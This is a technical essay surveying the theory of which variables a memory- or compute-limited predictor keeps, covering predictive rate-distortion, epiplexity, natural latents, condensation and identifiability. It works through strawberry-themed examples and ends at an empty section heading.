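Perfect prediction often requires unlimited memory, so many predictors must forget some of what they observe. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, point out that an organism may need only coarse information about its surroundings. When slime mould cells gather into a fruiting body, for example, each cell tracks only the concentration gradient of one chemical. Storing a shorter summary can also save computation, because every later calculation that uses it takes less work.

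*Predictive rate-distortion* is the theory of what to keep. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, write R for the predictor's memory state and look for the way of assigning pasts to memory states that maximises

$$I(R;\text{future}) - \lambda\, I(\text{past};R)$$

The first term is the information the memory carries about the future. The second is the information it keeps about the past, and λ sets the penalty for each bit kept.

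Suppose a strawberry is equally likely to be in any of four slots along a tray, and people sometimes bump the table. A blurry camera's next reading will show only which half of the tray is red. The chance that the reading will show red in the left half is 95% if the strawberry is now in the first slot, 85% if it is in the second, 15% if it is in the third and 5% if it is in the fourth.

| What the predictor remembers | Memory (bits) | Information about the next reading (bits) |
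|---|---|---|
| The exact slot | 2 | 0.552 |
| Left half or right half | 1 | 0.531 |
| End slot or middle slot | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting the position within each half saves 1 bit of memory and loses only about 0.02 bits of information about the next reading. If the predictor instead uses its one bit to remember whether the strawberry is at an end or in the middle, it can't predict the reading at all. If each past must map to a single memory state, the exact slot is worth storing only when λ, the weight on memory use, is below about 0.021, while the half is worth storing up to about 0.53.

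The general solution sorts pasts by how similar their forecasts are. The probability of assigning past x to memory state r is proportional to

$$P(r)\;2^{-D\left(P(\text{future}\mid x)\,\|\,P(\text{future}\mid r)\right)/\lambda}$$

The forecast from the first slot differs from the average forecast for the left half by a KL divergence of 0.02 bits, and from the average for the right half by 2.9 bits. The first slot is therefore almost always grouped with the left half. Still and colleagues prove that as λ approaches zero, the memory states become the causal states. If λ is exactly zero, there is no penalty for extra memory, so lossless summaries that keep useless distinctions score as well as those that don't.

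A bit of memory can supply at most one bit of information about the future. Bits that store the strawberry's position come close to that limit, because the strawberry usually stays put and the camera can see it. Storing the position of one air molecule would barely help a predictor of pixels, because collisions soon randomise that position and it has no visible effect. A predictor with little memory therefore has good reason to keep variables that last and affect what it has to predict. The positions of objects often qualify, but so does whether the light is on, and a familiar film playing in the background might take up more of the memory than the strawberry.

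### When every bit is equally useful

This argument for objects fails in a deterministic, reversible world if the predictor has to predict everything. Still and colleagues study the repeating sequence 00110011, which has four phases, so a perfect predictor needs 2 bits of memory. With only 1 bit, their method records whether the next two symbols will match. This gives exactly 1 bit of information about the future, but so would any other way of sorting the four phases into two pairs. They call this the worst case for compression, because each bit of memory removed also removes a full bit of information about the future.

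The turntable and fan have the same problem when both turn steadily. The full state takes 6 bits. A predictor with room for 3 could store the strawberry's slot, the fan's position or one of many mixtures of the two, and each would supply 3 bits about the future. A memory limit favours some variables over others only if some details are less useful for prediction, either because they are noisy or because the predictor doesn't have to forecast them.

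Even then, there may be no obvious best trade-off between a model's size and how much it predicts. In another of their examples, two of every three symbols are coin tosses, and the third is 1 if exactly one of those two is 1. A model about a third of the full size captures half of the information about the next two symbols, but one that captures 90% has to be 70% of the full size. The process itself doesn't determine which of these models to use.

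A shortage of data also favours coarse models. With few observations, chance patterns can look like real differences between pasts. Still and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each state from the measured information. For a sequence of 100 binary symbols, with forecasts of the next two, the penalty is about 0.023 bits per state, so an extra state is worth adding only if it raises the measured information by more than that.

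### The smallest model may not have meaningful states

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how to make a model of the world smaller without changing its predictions. They want to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents. An agent sees only how its actions lead to observations, so it can't distinguish between two worlds that give those observations the same probabilities, and the designer can choose the smaller one.

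Merging states that give the same forecasts for every sequence of actions shrinks a model, but it doesn't always produce the smallest one, because a state can be redundant even when no other state matches it. For example, suppose a vending machine has four buttons, one for each kind of strawberry (red or green, ripe or unripe). A customer can test a strawberry's colour or its ripeness, but either test destroys it, and the machine then loads another at random. The four kinds all give different forecasts, so we can't merge any of them, and no ordinary probabilistic model of the machine has fewer than four states.

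But if we allow negative "probabilities", three states are enough. We can represent a green, unripe strawberry by giving "red and unripe" a weight of 1, "green and ripe" a weight of 1 and "red and ripe" a weight of −1. The weights add up to 1, and they give the correct chances of finding the strawberry red (1 + 0 − 1 = 0) and of finding it ripe (0 + 1 − 1 = 0).

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri show that a model with finitely many states can always reach the minimum size if it may use negative weights. Such a model is harder to interpret, because nobody can say which state the world is in or generate a typical history of its states. In the vending machine example, a linear probe could still read colour and ripeness separately from the weights, but no linear probe could tell whether the strawberry has exactly one of the two properties (red but unripe, or ripe but green).

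Merging works much better for a *predictive* model, one whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the past provides. Merging equivalent states then always leads to the same smallest predictive model, the version of the epsilon-machine for processes that respond to actions. It can still be much larger than a model that only has to generate the observations. (The three-state source described earlier needed infinitely many causal states.)

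Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model has every desirable property, so designers must choose between the smallest model and one whose states an agent could learn from experience. "Smallest" is itself ambiguous, because the model with the fewest states may not be the one whose states have the lowest entropy. Their result also suggests that pressure to keep a trained network small doesn't guarantee that its variables will stand for possible states of the world, because the network's activations can be negative.

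### Structure that a time-limited learner can extract

A pseudorandom number generator turns a short key into a long string of digits. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and predict the rest of the string, but to a program with a realistic amount of time the digits look like coin tosses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define structure and randomness relative to a computing budget. Of all the programs that run within time T, they choose the one that minimises

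$$|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X using the program's probabilities. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data. The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random within the budget. A long series of coin tosses has low epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, while a sequence that repeats 01 forever is low on both.

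Nobody can search all programs, so the paper estimates these quantities by training neural networks. The simpler method takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss stays 1 bit above its final value for the first million symbols and then drops to that value, the estimated epiplexity is a million bits. A more rigorous method adds up the divergences between a teacher network and a student network during training. It usually gives much smaller estimates but tends to rank datasets in a similar order.

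One of their experiments used cellular automata with rows of 64 cells. Networks of the type used for language models saw a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with a dataset of 100 million tokens (the units such a network reads). The three rules are equally easy to write down, but the results differed greatly:

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
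|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached its best predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps shift the row by 48 cells. A network can learn that shortcut quickly. The networks could find no shortcut for rule 30, even though a program that applied the rule 48 times would predict every cell correctly. Rule 54, the rule with the particles, falls between them because networks can predict some of what happens without carrying out every step.

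A second experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the intermediate rows. With a small computing budget, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule. Finzi and colleagues say epiplexity rose earlier because the direct networks had to learn about particles and their collisions.

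The experiments show that the networks extracted structure, but not that this structure consisted of particles, because losses and code lengths measure how much a network has learned without identifying what it learned. A longer program can also run faster without representing particles. Under rule 54, a cell's state after four steps depends on nine cells, so a program with a 512-entry table could jump four steps at a time and reach step 48 in 12 jumps. Such a table would also raise the epiplexity. Telling these explanations apart would require looking inside the networks for variables that track a γ particle and then changing those variables.

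### What the training target rewards

Images contain a lot of detail that a network can't predict. Finzi and colleagues found that over 99% of the information in a large set of small images was random to their networks. Text had the highest epiplexity of the types of data they compared. A model with limited capacity can capture only some of the details in images, and the training target determines which ones are useful to capture.

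*Learning Macroscopic Dynamics Without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (Han, Zhao and Li, 2026) studies this problem in models that compress a microstate into a few numbers and use them to predict a chosen macrovariable. Researchers often train such models to reconstruct the microstate as well, so that the numbers retain plenty of information, but reconstruction favors information about whatever varies most.

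Suppose the microstate consists of only two unrelated numbers, the strawberry's position u and the brightness of a curtain n. The model can store one number, and we want it to report u. Write $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ for the variances. If we give equal weight to reporting u and to reconstructing both numbers, the model does best to store the curtain's brightness whenever

$$\sigma_n^2 > 2\sigma_u^2$$

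Storing n then leaves the model with no information about the strawberry. Rewarding the model for predicting the next value of its stored number doesn't help, because each number in this example follows its own simple rule, so its current value is enough to predict the next one perfectly.

Training a network to predict the next frame rewards it for dropping some details that reconstruction would keep. If the curtain flickers at random, for example, storing its present brightness won't help predict the next frame. But if the brightness changes slowly and the curtain covers much more of the image than the strawberry, a small network would still store the curtain's brightness rather than the strawberry. A larger model could store both, but small objects would be among the last things it stored.

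Han, Zhao and Li tested their alternative, which omits reconstruction, on simulations of an epidemic, a mixture of two kinds of particles and a stretching polymer. Its prediction errors were 0.11 for the epidemic, 0.26 for the mixture and 0.11 for the polymer, in units of each macrovariable's normal variation. The best method that used reconstruction had errors of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.59, so the advantage was small for the mixture.

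Removing reconstruction alone increased the errors to 0.63, 0.77 and 0.64. A model can reduce its error in predicting its own internal numbers by making those numbers smaller. Dividing them all by ten divides the squared error by a hundred without improving the forecasts of the macrovariable. Han and colleagues prevent this by training the model to match targets from a temporarily frozen copy of itself.

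The mathematical analysis covers only linear systems, and the researchers chose the macrovariables, such as the fraction of people infected. The results are good evidence that the target affects which information a small model retains, but they don't show that a model would discover the infected fraction if nobody had chosen it as the target.

### Would a much stronger predictor stop using objects?

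If objects are useful because memory and computing power are limited, relaxing those limits might make objects unnecessary. The rule 54 experiment seems to show this on a small scale: once the networks could work through every step, the extra structure disappeared. In theory, too, a predictor keeps finer distinctions as limits on memory loosen, and a perfect predictor of everything does not need to single out objects. Training also penalises the small errors that come from treating a strawberry as one solid thing, which pushes a predictor with spare capacity to replace that description with a more accurate one.

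Finzi and colleagues accept that a very short program might predict natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but they say the computation would probably be too demanding for any observer that could physically exist. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* notes that simulations of atomic motion must use time steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and that following even millions to billions of atoms for long periods is generally intractable.

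A 20-gram strawberry has about 2 × 10²⁴ atoms, and simulating every atom for one second would take about 2 × 10³⁹ updates. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need over 60 trillion years, even if each update took only one operation. The predictor would also need to know the atoms' starting positions. A camera with 100 by 100 red or white pixels supplies at most 10,000 bits per frame. At 30 frames a second, it would need about 200 billion years to supply one bit per atom.

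I find this reply convincing against the idea that a stronger predictor would simulate a kitchen atom by atom. But many levels of description lie between atoms and objects. A stronger predictor might represent the strawberry as a mesh of thousands of points, each with its own softness and moisture, or use coarse variables that nobody has named. The mesh would still determine the strawberry's position, but the predictor might not store that position separately.

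There is some reason to expect the predictor to keep the strawberry's position even when it also tracks finer detail. When the strawberry slides across a plate, one change of position predicts most of the movement of every point in the mesh, and the predictor can use its remaining computing time for small corrections. This helps as long as computing time is limited at all. It helps less with things that change shape, such as smoke or spilled milk, because a single position predicts little about their parts.

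For natural data and realistic amounts of computing power, Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure. But a larger model may find more structure without containing the variables of a smaller one. Small artificial worlds are also a poor guide, because a network often has enough computing power to apply their exact rules. If a network trained on rule 54 has no variables for particles, it may have been able to simulate the rule directly, and in that case we could conclude little about a network trained on a kitchen.

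## When must two good predictors share the same variables?

Suppose two cameras photograph the kitchen, and the strawberry is either red or green. Alice's model explains both pictures by the strawberry's colour, plus random grain that differs between the cameras. Bob's model has no variable for the strawberry. It samples the first picture from a huge table of probabilities, then samples the second from a table of probabilities given the first. If Bob's tables are accurate, the two models give every pair of pictures the same probability, so no observation could be evidence for one model over the other.

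The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of problem famous for scientific theories. Limits on memory would force Bob to give up the table, but we can't tell from those limits what he would replace it with. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, no matter how his model works or which variables it uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

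Call the two pictures X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between them if they are independent once we know it:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid \lambda) = P(x_1\mid \lambda)\,P(x_2\mid \lambda)$$

Λ then accounts for all the information the pictures share. If the condition holds only approximately, the error is $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$, the information the pictures still share once we know Λ.

A latent is *redundant* if each picture alone is enough to determine it. The redundancy errors are $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one picture. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant.

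The strawberry's colour is a natural latent in Alice's model. It is redundant, because either picture shows it, and it mediates, because the grain in one picture is independent of the grain in the other. Bob's latent is the whole first picture. It mediates, because once we know the first picture, the second adds no information about it, but it isn't redundant, because the second picture doesn't show the first one's grain. A constant is redundant but doesn't mediate, because it doesn't account for what the pictures have in common.

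Any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R can be computed as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂). Given M, the pictures are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both are equal to R, so R is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if R has a single value for each value of M.

The approximate version adds up the errors:

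$$H(R\mid M) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid M) + H(R\mid X_1) + H(R\mid X_2)$$

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the two pictures, and each uses a latent that mediates. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. She can translate from his model into hers without knowing anything else about his.

Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either the first picture or the second as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each picture on its own, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

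Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

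Nearly all of that comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of coins are within 0.03 of fair. For those coins, the second batch leaves close to a full bit of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. If we allow 0.058 bits for each redundancy error, then by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so one of those errors is zero and the bound is 0.058 bits, compared with a true value of about 0.04.

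The majority isn't itself a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time.

### Where natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists between two observations when some quantity can be determined from either one, and the observations are independent once we know its value. The strawberry in the shaken bowl meets this condition. Let X₁ be its position now and X₂ its position a second later. We can tell from either position whether the strawberry is in the bowl or the cup. If we know it is in the bowl, X₁ doesn't help us predict where in the bowl it will be next. The container is therefore a natural latent between the two times.

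Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as *timescale separation*. Over some period, part of the system's state almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of that period. If someone moves the strawberry between containers about once a day, which container it is in is a good natural latent over a minute but useless over a month.

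Temperature works in a similar way across space. Each small chunk of a gas at equilibrium contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Collisions scramble the details, so chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

These cases depend on how we divide the observations, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are complete microstates of a deterministic, reversible kitchen at successive moments. Each determines the other, so every function of the microstate is redundant, and only a variable that determines the whole microstate mediates between them. The natural latent is therefore the complete microstate, as the causal state was. A natural latent can be coarser only if each observation omits part of the microstate or the kitchen changes partly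 at random.

But even slight noise rules out an exact natural latent. Suppose the first camera reports "red" or "green", and the second gives the same report except that one time in a hundred it reports the result of a coin toss. Any variable that can be computed with certainty from either camera's report alone must have the same value for red–red as for red–green, because the first camera reports red in both cases. It must also have the same value for red–green as for green–green, because the second camera reports green in both. The same argument links green–green to green–red, so the variable is constant. According to *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), noise at this level cuts the information that both sides can extract with certainty from 1 bit to 0, though their mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

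### The price of approximation

That essay connects natural latents with two much older measures of what two observations share. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner used the largest variable that can be computed from either observation alone. In 1975, Aaron Wyner used the simplest variable that mediates between them. Mutual information always lies between the two measures. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.53 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

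*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how close to exact a latent can get. It measures redundancy errors by what each picture adds about the latent once we have the other, which leaves out any noise that neither picture reveals. For any two observations and any latent,

$$I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1) = \big[I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)\big] + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

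The left side is the total redundancy error. The right side adds what the latent contains beyond the information the observations share (in square brackets) to the shared information it doesn't explain (the last term). The bracketed part can be negative. For a constant latent, it cancels the last term, so the redundancy error is zero even though the latent explains nothing. If a latent explains everything the observations share, the last term is zero, and the redundancy error is what the latent contains beyond that shared information.

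The essay fully solves the case where the two observations are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with correlation ρ. A latent that explains everything they share must have an average redundancy error of at least $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits per observation. With a correlation of 0.8, the observations share 0.74 bits and the error is at least 0.42 bits. If the latent leaves 0.05 bits unexplained, this minimum falls to about 0.26 bits. The best compromise makes all the errors equal, at 0.16 bits each.

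The error for a complete explanation rises towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, but is zero when they are identical. A die with an unknown bias shows where the half bit comes from. If Alice and Bob each roll it the same large number of times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however much data she already had.

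The essay concludes that observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. This seems right but fairly harmless for a continuous quantity, because losing half a bit matters little when both observers know a temperature to ten bits. The loss can be much smaller for a yes-or-no question. With the 1% noise above, the first camera's report is a perfect mediator, and only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about that report remain given the second camera's. So two models can share "there is a strawberry" more exactly than they share its position.

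### Predictors that only nearly agree

The translation theorem tolerates errors in the latents, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two trained networks never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that even small differences in prediction can matter a great deal.

Imagine a cable that carries a picture of a million random bits. If the cable works, it outputs the picture unchanged. If it is broken, it outputs random noise. Alice assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰ to the cable being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for a picture of a million bits.

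For Alice, the picture is a natural latent between the two ends of the cable, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends are almost certainly unrelated, so an empty latent is natural, with an equally small error. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits about the pictures that Bob's lacks. We can make this gap as large as we like relative to the difference in their predictions by using a larger picture.

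The essay suggests three repairs. The first is to measure the difference between predictions in another way, since 50 bits of evidence is enough to overturn almost any belief. The second is to accept only latents built by redrawing each part of the data from its distribution given the other parts. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's latents would still differ by about a million bits of content, but their forecasts given any particular value of the latent would differ by only about 100 bits on average. This construction has a general bound, though it gets worse as the number of parts grows. The third is to assume one true distribution and ask which latents are natural for that distribution.

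The counterexample is a gap in the theory. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement, though they say that a version based on the lengths of computer programs is. The counterexample is less worrying for two networks that learn from similar data. A single picture that arrives intact would convince Bob that the cable works, because a broken cable would produce a match by chance only once in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ tries. The counterexample is more worrying in rare situations that neither network has seen, where their predictions may rest on different guesses.

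### From noisy latents to functions of the data

A latent in someone's model can include randomness that appears nowhere in the data, such as an imaginary coin toss attached to the strawberry's colour, whereas a macrovariable's value is fixed by the state of the world. To infer from a natural latent in the model that the world has a matching macrovariable, we need to replace a noisy latent with a function of the observations without making the errors much worse.

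Wentworth and Lorell's first attempt relied on a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It takes a noisy latent that is nearly redundant and draws a new version of it using only one of the two observations. The new version passes one redundancy test perfectly, and the theorem said that its error on the other would stay within a fixed multiple of the original errors. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found counterexamples, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that stronger ones make the error unbounded. (Resampling does work if we measure errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.)

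*Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) still achieves the larger goal, with a proof that Lorell used AI models to produce in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some function of the data has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best noisy latent. Others soon lowered the constant to 698 and then 96, extended the result to any number of observations, and showed that the constant can't be below about 1.948.

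The size of the constant matters. If a noisy latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that some function of the data has an error below 1.8 bits, and that guarantee is useless for a yes-or-no variable. A factor of 96 guarantees an error below 0.1 bits. A stronger version of the theorem, in which the function must also mediate at least as well as the noisy latent, is false because a noisy latent can reveal a bit some of the time and a function of the data cannot.

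### Condensation: many overlapping variables

A natural latent is a single variable that has to account for everything the observations share. In most scenes, what they share comes from several overlapping sources. Suppose a photograph shows two bicycles, and we take three small patches from each. The lighting affects all six patches, each bicycle's paint affects three, and each patch has its own dirt.

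There is no natural latent over all six patches. The lighting is redundant, but it doesn't explain why patches of the same bicycle match. The lighting and both paint colours together explain everything, but no single patch shows both colours.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* handles such cases by labeling each latent variable with the set of observations it bears on, so $Y_A$ is the latent that bears on the observations in A. The lighting is $Y_{123456}$, the first bicycle's paint is $Y_{123}$, and the dirt on the first patch is $Y_1$. We must be able to reconstruct each patch exactly from the latents that bear on it.

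Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile small. Ordinary compression would put everything in one dense notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch for every question.

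The *conditioned score* measures the size of the pile for a set of questions B:

$$\text{score}(B) = \sum_{A\cap B\ne\varnothing} H\big(Y_A \mid \text{all } Y_C \text{ with } C\supsetneq A\big)$$

The score counts only the information each latent adds beyond the more general ones above it. It is always at least $H(X_B)$, the entropy of the observations in B. A condensation is *perfect* if its score equals this minimum for every B.

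Suppose the lighting is bright or dim (1 bit), each bicycle has one of eight colours (3 bits each), each patch has one of four dirt patterns (2 bits each), and all of these are independent. If every patch clearly shows its lighting, paint and dirt, the scores in bits are:

| How the model stores the information | One patch | Two patches, same bicycle | Two patches, different bicycles | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
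| A separate description of each patch | 6 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| One variable for the whole scene | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Lighting, two paints, six dirt patterns | 6 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Lowest possible score | 6 | 8 | 11 | 19 |

Only the third scheme reaches the minimum in every column. In general, a condensation is perfect when two conditions hold. First, each observation must determine all the latents relevant to it, as when one patch shows both the lighting and the paint. Second, once we know the more general latents above a given latent, that latent must be independent of all others except the more specific ones below it.

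If two models are both perfect condensations of the same observations, then for any set A of observations, the latents in one model that bear on every observation in A, and possibly on others, determine the corresponding latents in the other model. This is the agreement theorem, and its proof repeats the earlier argument about mediators. For example, Bob's latents for the first bicycle and the lighting mediate between patches 1 and 2. Alice's corresponding latents can be computed from either patch alone, so Bob's latents determine hers.

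The theorem matches groups of latents, whose individual members may differ. If the eight colours are arranged in a circle, Bob could replace the paint colour with an apparent colour, which is the paint colour shifted one step round the circle when the light is dim. He would score the same as Alice. His lighting and apparent colour together determine her lighting and paint colour, but his apparent colour alone doesn't determine the paint colour. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) sums up the theory as, roughly, the claim that agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. That is true here only if "the bicycle's colour" includes the light falling on it.

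Condensation contains natural latents as a special case. For the three patches of one bicycle, the lighting and paint together form an ordinary natural latent. For all six patches, the lighting and both paints form a weak natural latent, which any five patches determine even though no single patch does. Conversely, any natural latent gives a simple condensation, with the latent at the top and a separate variable for each observation's details.

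### When one patch isn't enough

A single patch of a real photograph may not be enough to distinguish lighting from paint, because orange paint in dim light can look much like brown paint in bright light. The score for a single patch then exceeds the minimum by exactly the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the patch.

*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the conditions so that it may take several observations to determine a latent. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two biased dice from a larger collection, and it takes many sums involving the same die to reveal its bias. If the latents are relevant to sufficiently different sets of observations, the latents of two models that meet the relaxed conditions should still match one to one.

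Parts and wholes often violate that last requirement. The shape of a tree affects many points in an image, and the shape of one branch affects some of the same points. If we need to see the branch to work out the shape of the tree, the two latents don't separate cleanly.

For example, suppose a strawberry takes a random walk, moving one step left or right each second for 1,000 seconds. Alice's model first stores its position at second 500, then its positions at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Bob's model first stores its position at second 480. Both schemes explain the walk equally well, because once we know the position at any moment, knowing the path before it doesn't help us predict the path after it. No variable of Alice's exactly matches one of Bob's, but a few of Bob's variables together nearly determine each of hers. Eisenstat treats it as an open question whether this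 is the best agreement we can expect. This agreement is at least enough to translate between the two models.

### Identifiability theorems in machine learning

Machine learning researchers approach the same problem by assuming that particular latent variables generated the data and asking whether a given training method recovers them, rather than what any two models must share. The latents are *identifiable* if the method must recover them, up to some harmless change such as relabelling.

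Without further assumptions, two good predictors usually don't have to share the same variables. For example, if we plot two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance as points in a plane, and rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the distribution of points stays the same. A model fitted only to separate points therefore can't distinguish the rotated variables from the original ones.

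Changes over time can distinguish between sets of variables that otherwise fit equally well. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that trains a network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related frames, such as two nearby moments in a video. The method also requires the lists to have a standard Gaussian distribution over the whole dataset, which stops the network from giving every frame the same list.

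Suppose the world has independent Gaussian latents, such as position and brightness, and each has correlation ρ between one frame and the next. Any function of the latents splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts make up fractions w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance, its correlation between frames is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots$$

With ρ = 0.9, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training favours the highest correlation, so the best possible network uses only linear functions. The Gaussian requirement then forces the network's list of numbers to be a rotation (possibly with a reflection) of the true latents. The best network can't twist the plane into a spiral, because that would reduce the correlation.

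Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent latents, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this type of training always gives a linear answer. They verified their proofs in Lean, assuming some standard results. Another theorem bounds how much worse the answer can be when training falls slightly short of the optimum.

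In experiments with artificial data, a linear readout recovered up to 2,048 latent variables, explaining over 99.9% of their variance. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, a linear readout explained about 95% of the variance when the joint angles were Gaussian and changed slowly. It did worse on recordings of an arm pursuing goals, explaining 71% for the first joint and none for the second when the training pairs were consecutive frames.

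Part of the reason may be that the variables change at different speeds. Suppose the strawberry's position has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and its ripeness has a correlation of 0.9. The quadratic function of position has a correlation of about 0.98, which is still higher than ripeness. A method that only requires its numbers to be uncorrelated would therefore do better by storing position twice, once in linear and once in quadratic form, and leaving out ripeness.

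These results complement the theory of natural latents. Two imperfectly correlated Gaussian frames have no exact natural latent, yet networks trained in this way must still agree up to a rotation, because they share a training method as well as a world. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem holds whatever method Bob uses, so it needs stronger assumptions about the world.

Some identifiability theorems rely on other kinds of variety instead of time. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes in the data are diverse enough, without assuming a particular formula for how concepts produce observations. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study when variation across known attributes reveals the latent variables and determines what to expect for attributes that don't appear in the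 data. Both approaches would have little variation to use in a kitchen where every strawberry is red.

### Computable from a model or explicit in it

The translation theorem applies to a network that predicts the next frame. Let X₁ be the present frame, X₂ the next one, and B the activations at some layer that all the information has to pass through. If the forecasts are perfect, B mediates between the frames, because nothing else in X₁ would improve the forecast. If they aren't perfect, the mediation error is at most the amount by which the network's average loss exceeds the best possible loss. This gives

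$$H(\text{slot}\mid B) \;\le\; \text{excess loss} + H(\text{slot}\mid X_1) + H(\text{slot}\mid X_2)$$

Suppose the excess loss is 0.1 bits per frame, and either frame alone leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the strawberry's slot. Then the activations leave at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the slot, whatever the design of the network.

This is a strong conclusion from weak assumptions, but its conditions are hard to meet. On a grid of 10,000 pixels, an excess loss of 0.001 bits per pixel adds up to 10 bits per frame. The slot contains only 3 bits, so the bound is then uninformative. The bound also fails if the strawberry is out of sight in either frame.

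Even a tight bound guarantees only that someone could *compute* the slot from the activations. Bob's table meets the theorem's conditions because the first picture determines the strawberry's colour, but nothing in his model stands for that colour. An early layer of a network could be similar if it still holds the whole frame almost unchanged. The activations could also hold the slot in encrypted form, which a simple probe can't decode.

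Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should therefore tend to represent natural latents. If the channel carried only what the two parts share, its contents would be a relabelling of the natural latent. That would rule out storing the whole frame, but not encryption.

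Klindt and colleagues' result does rule it out, at least in their Gaussian world, because a linear probe can undo a rotation. But a rotation can still mix variables, so *DSReg* (2026) sets the stricter goal of recovering each latent separately, up to order and sign. For example, a network could store the sum of the strawberry's position and ripeness in one number and the difference in another. A probe could read the position by adding the two numbers and halving the result, but changing only one of the numbers to move the strawberry would also change its ripeness.

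## What do networks trained on artificial processes represent?

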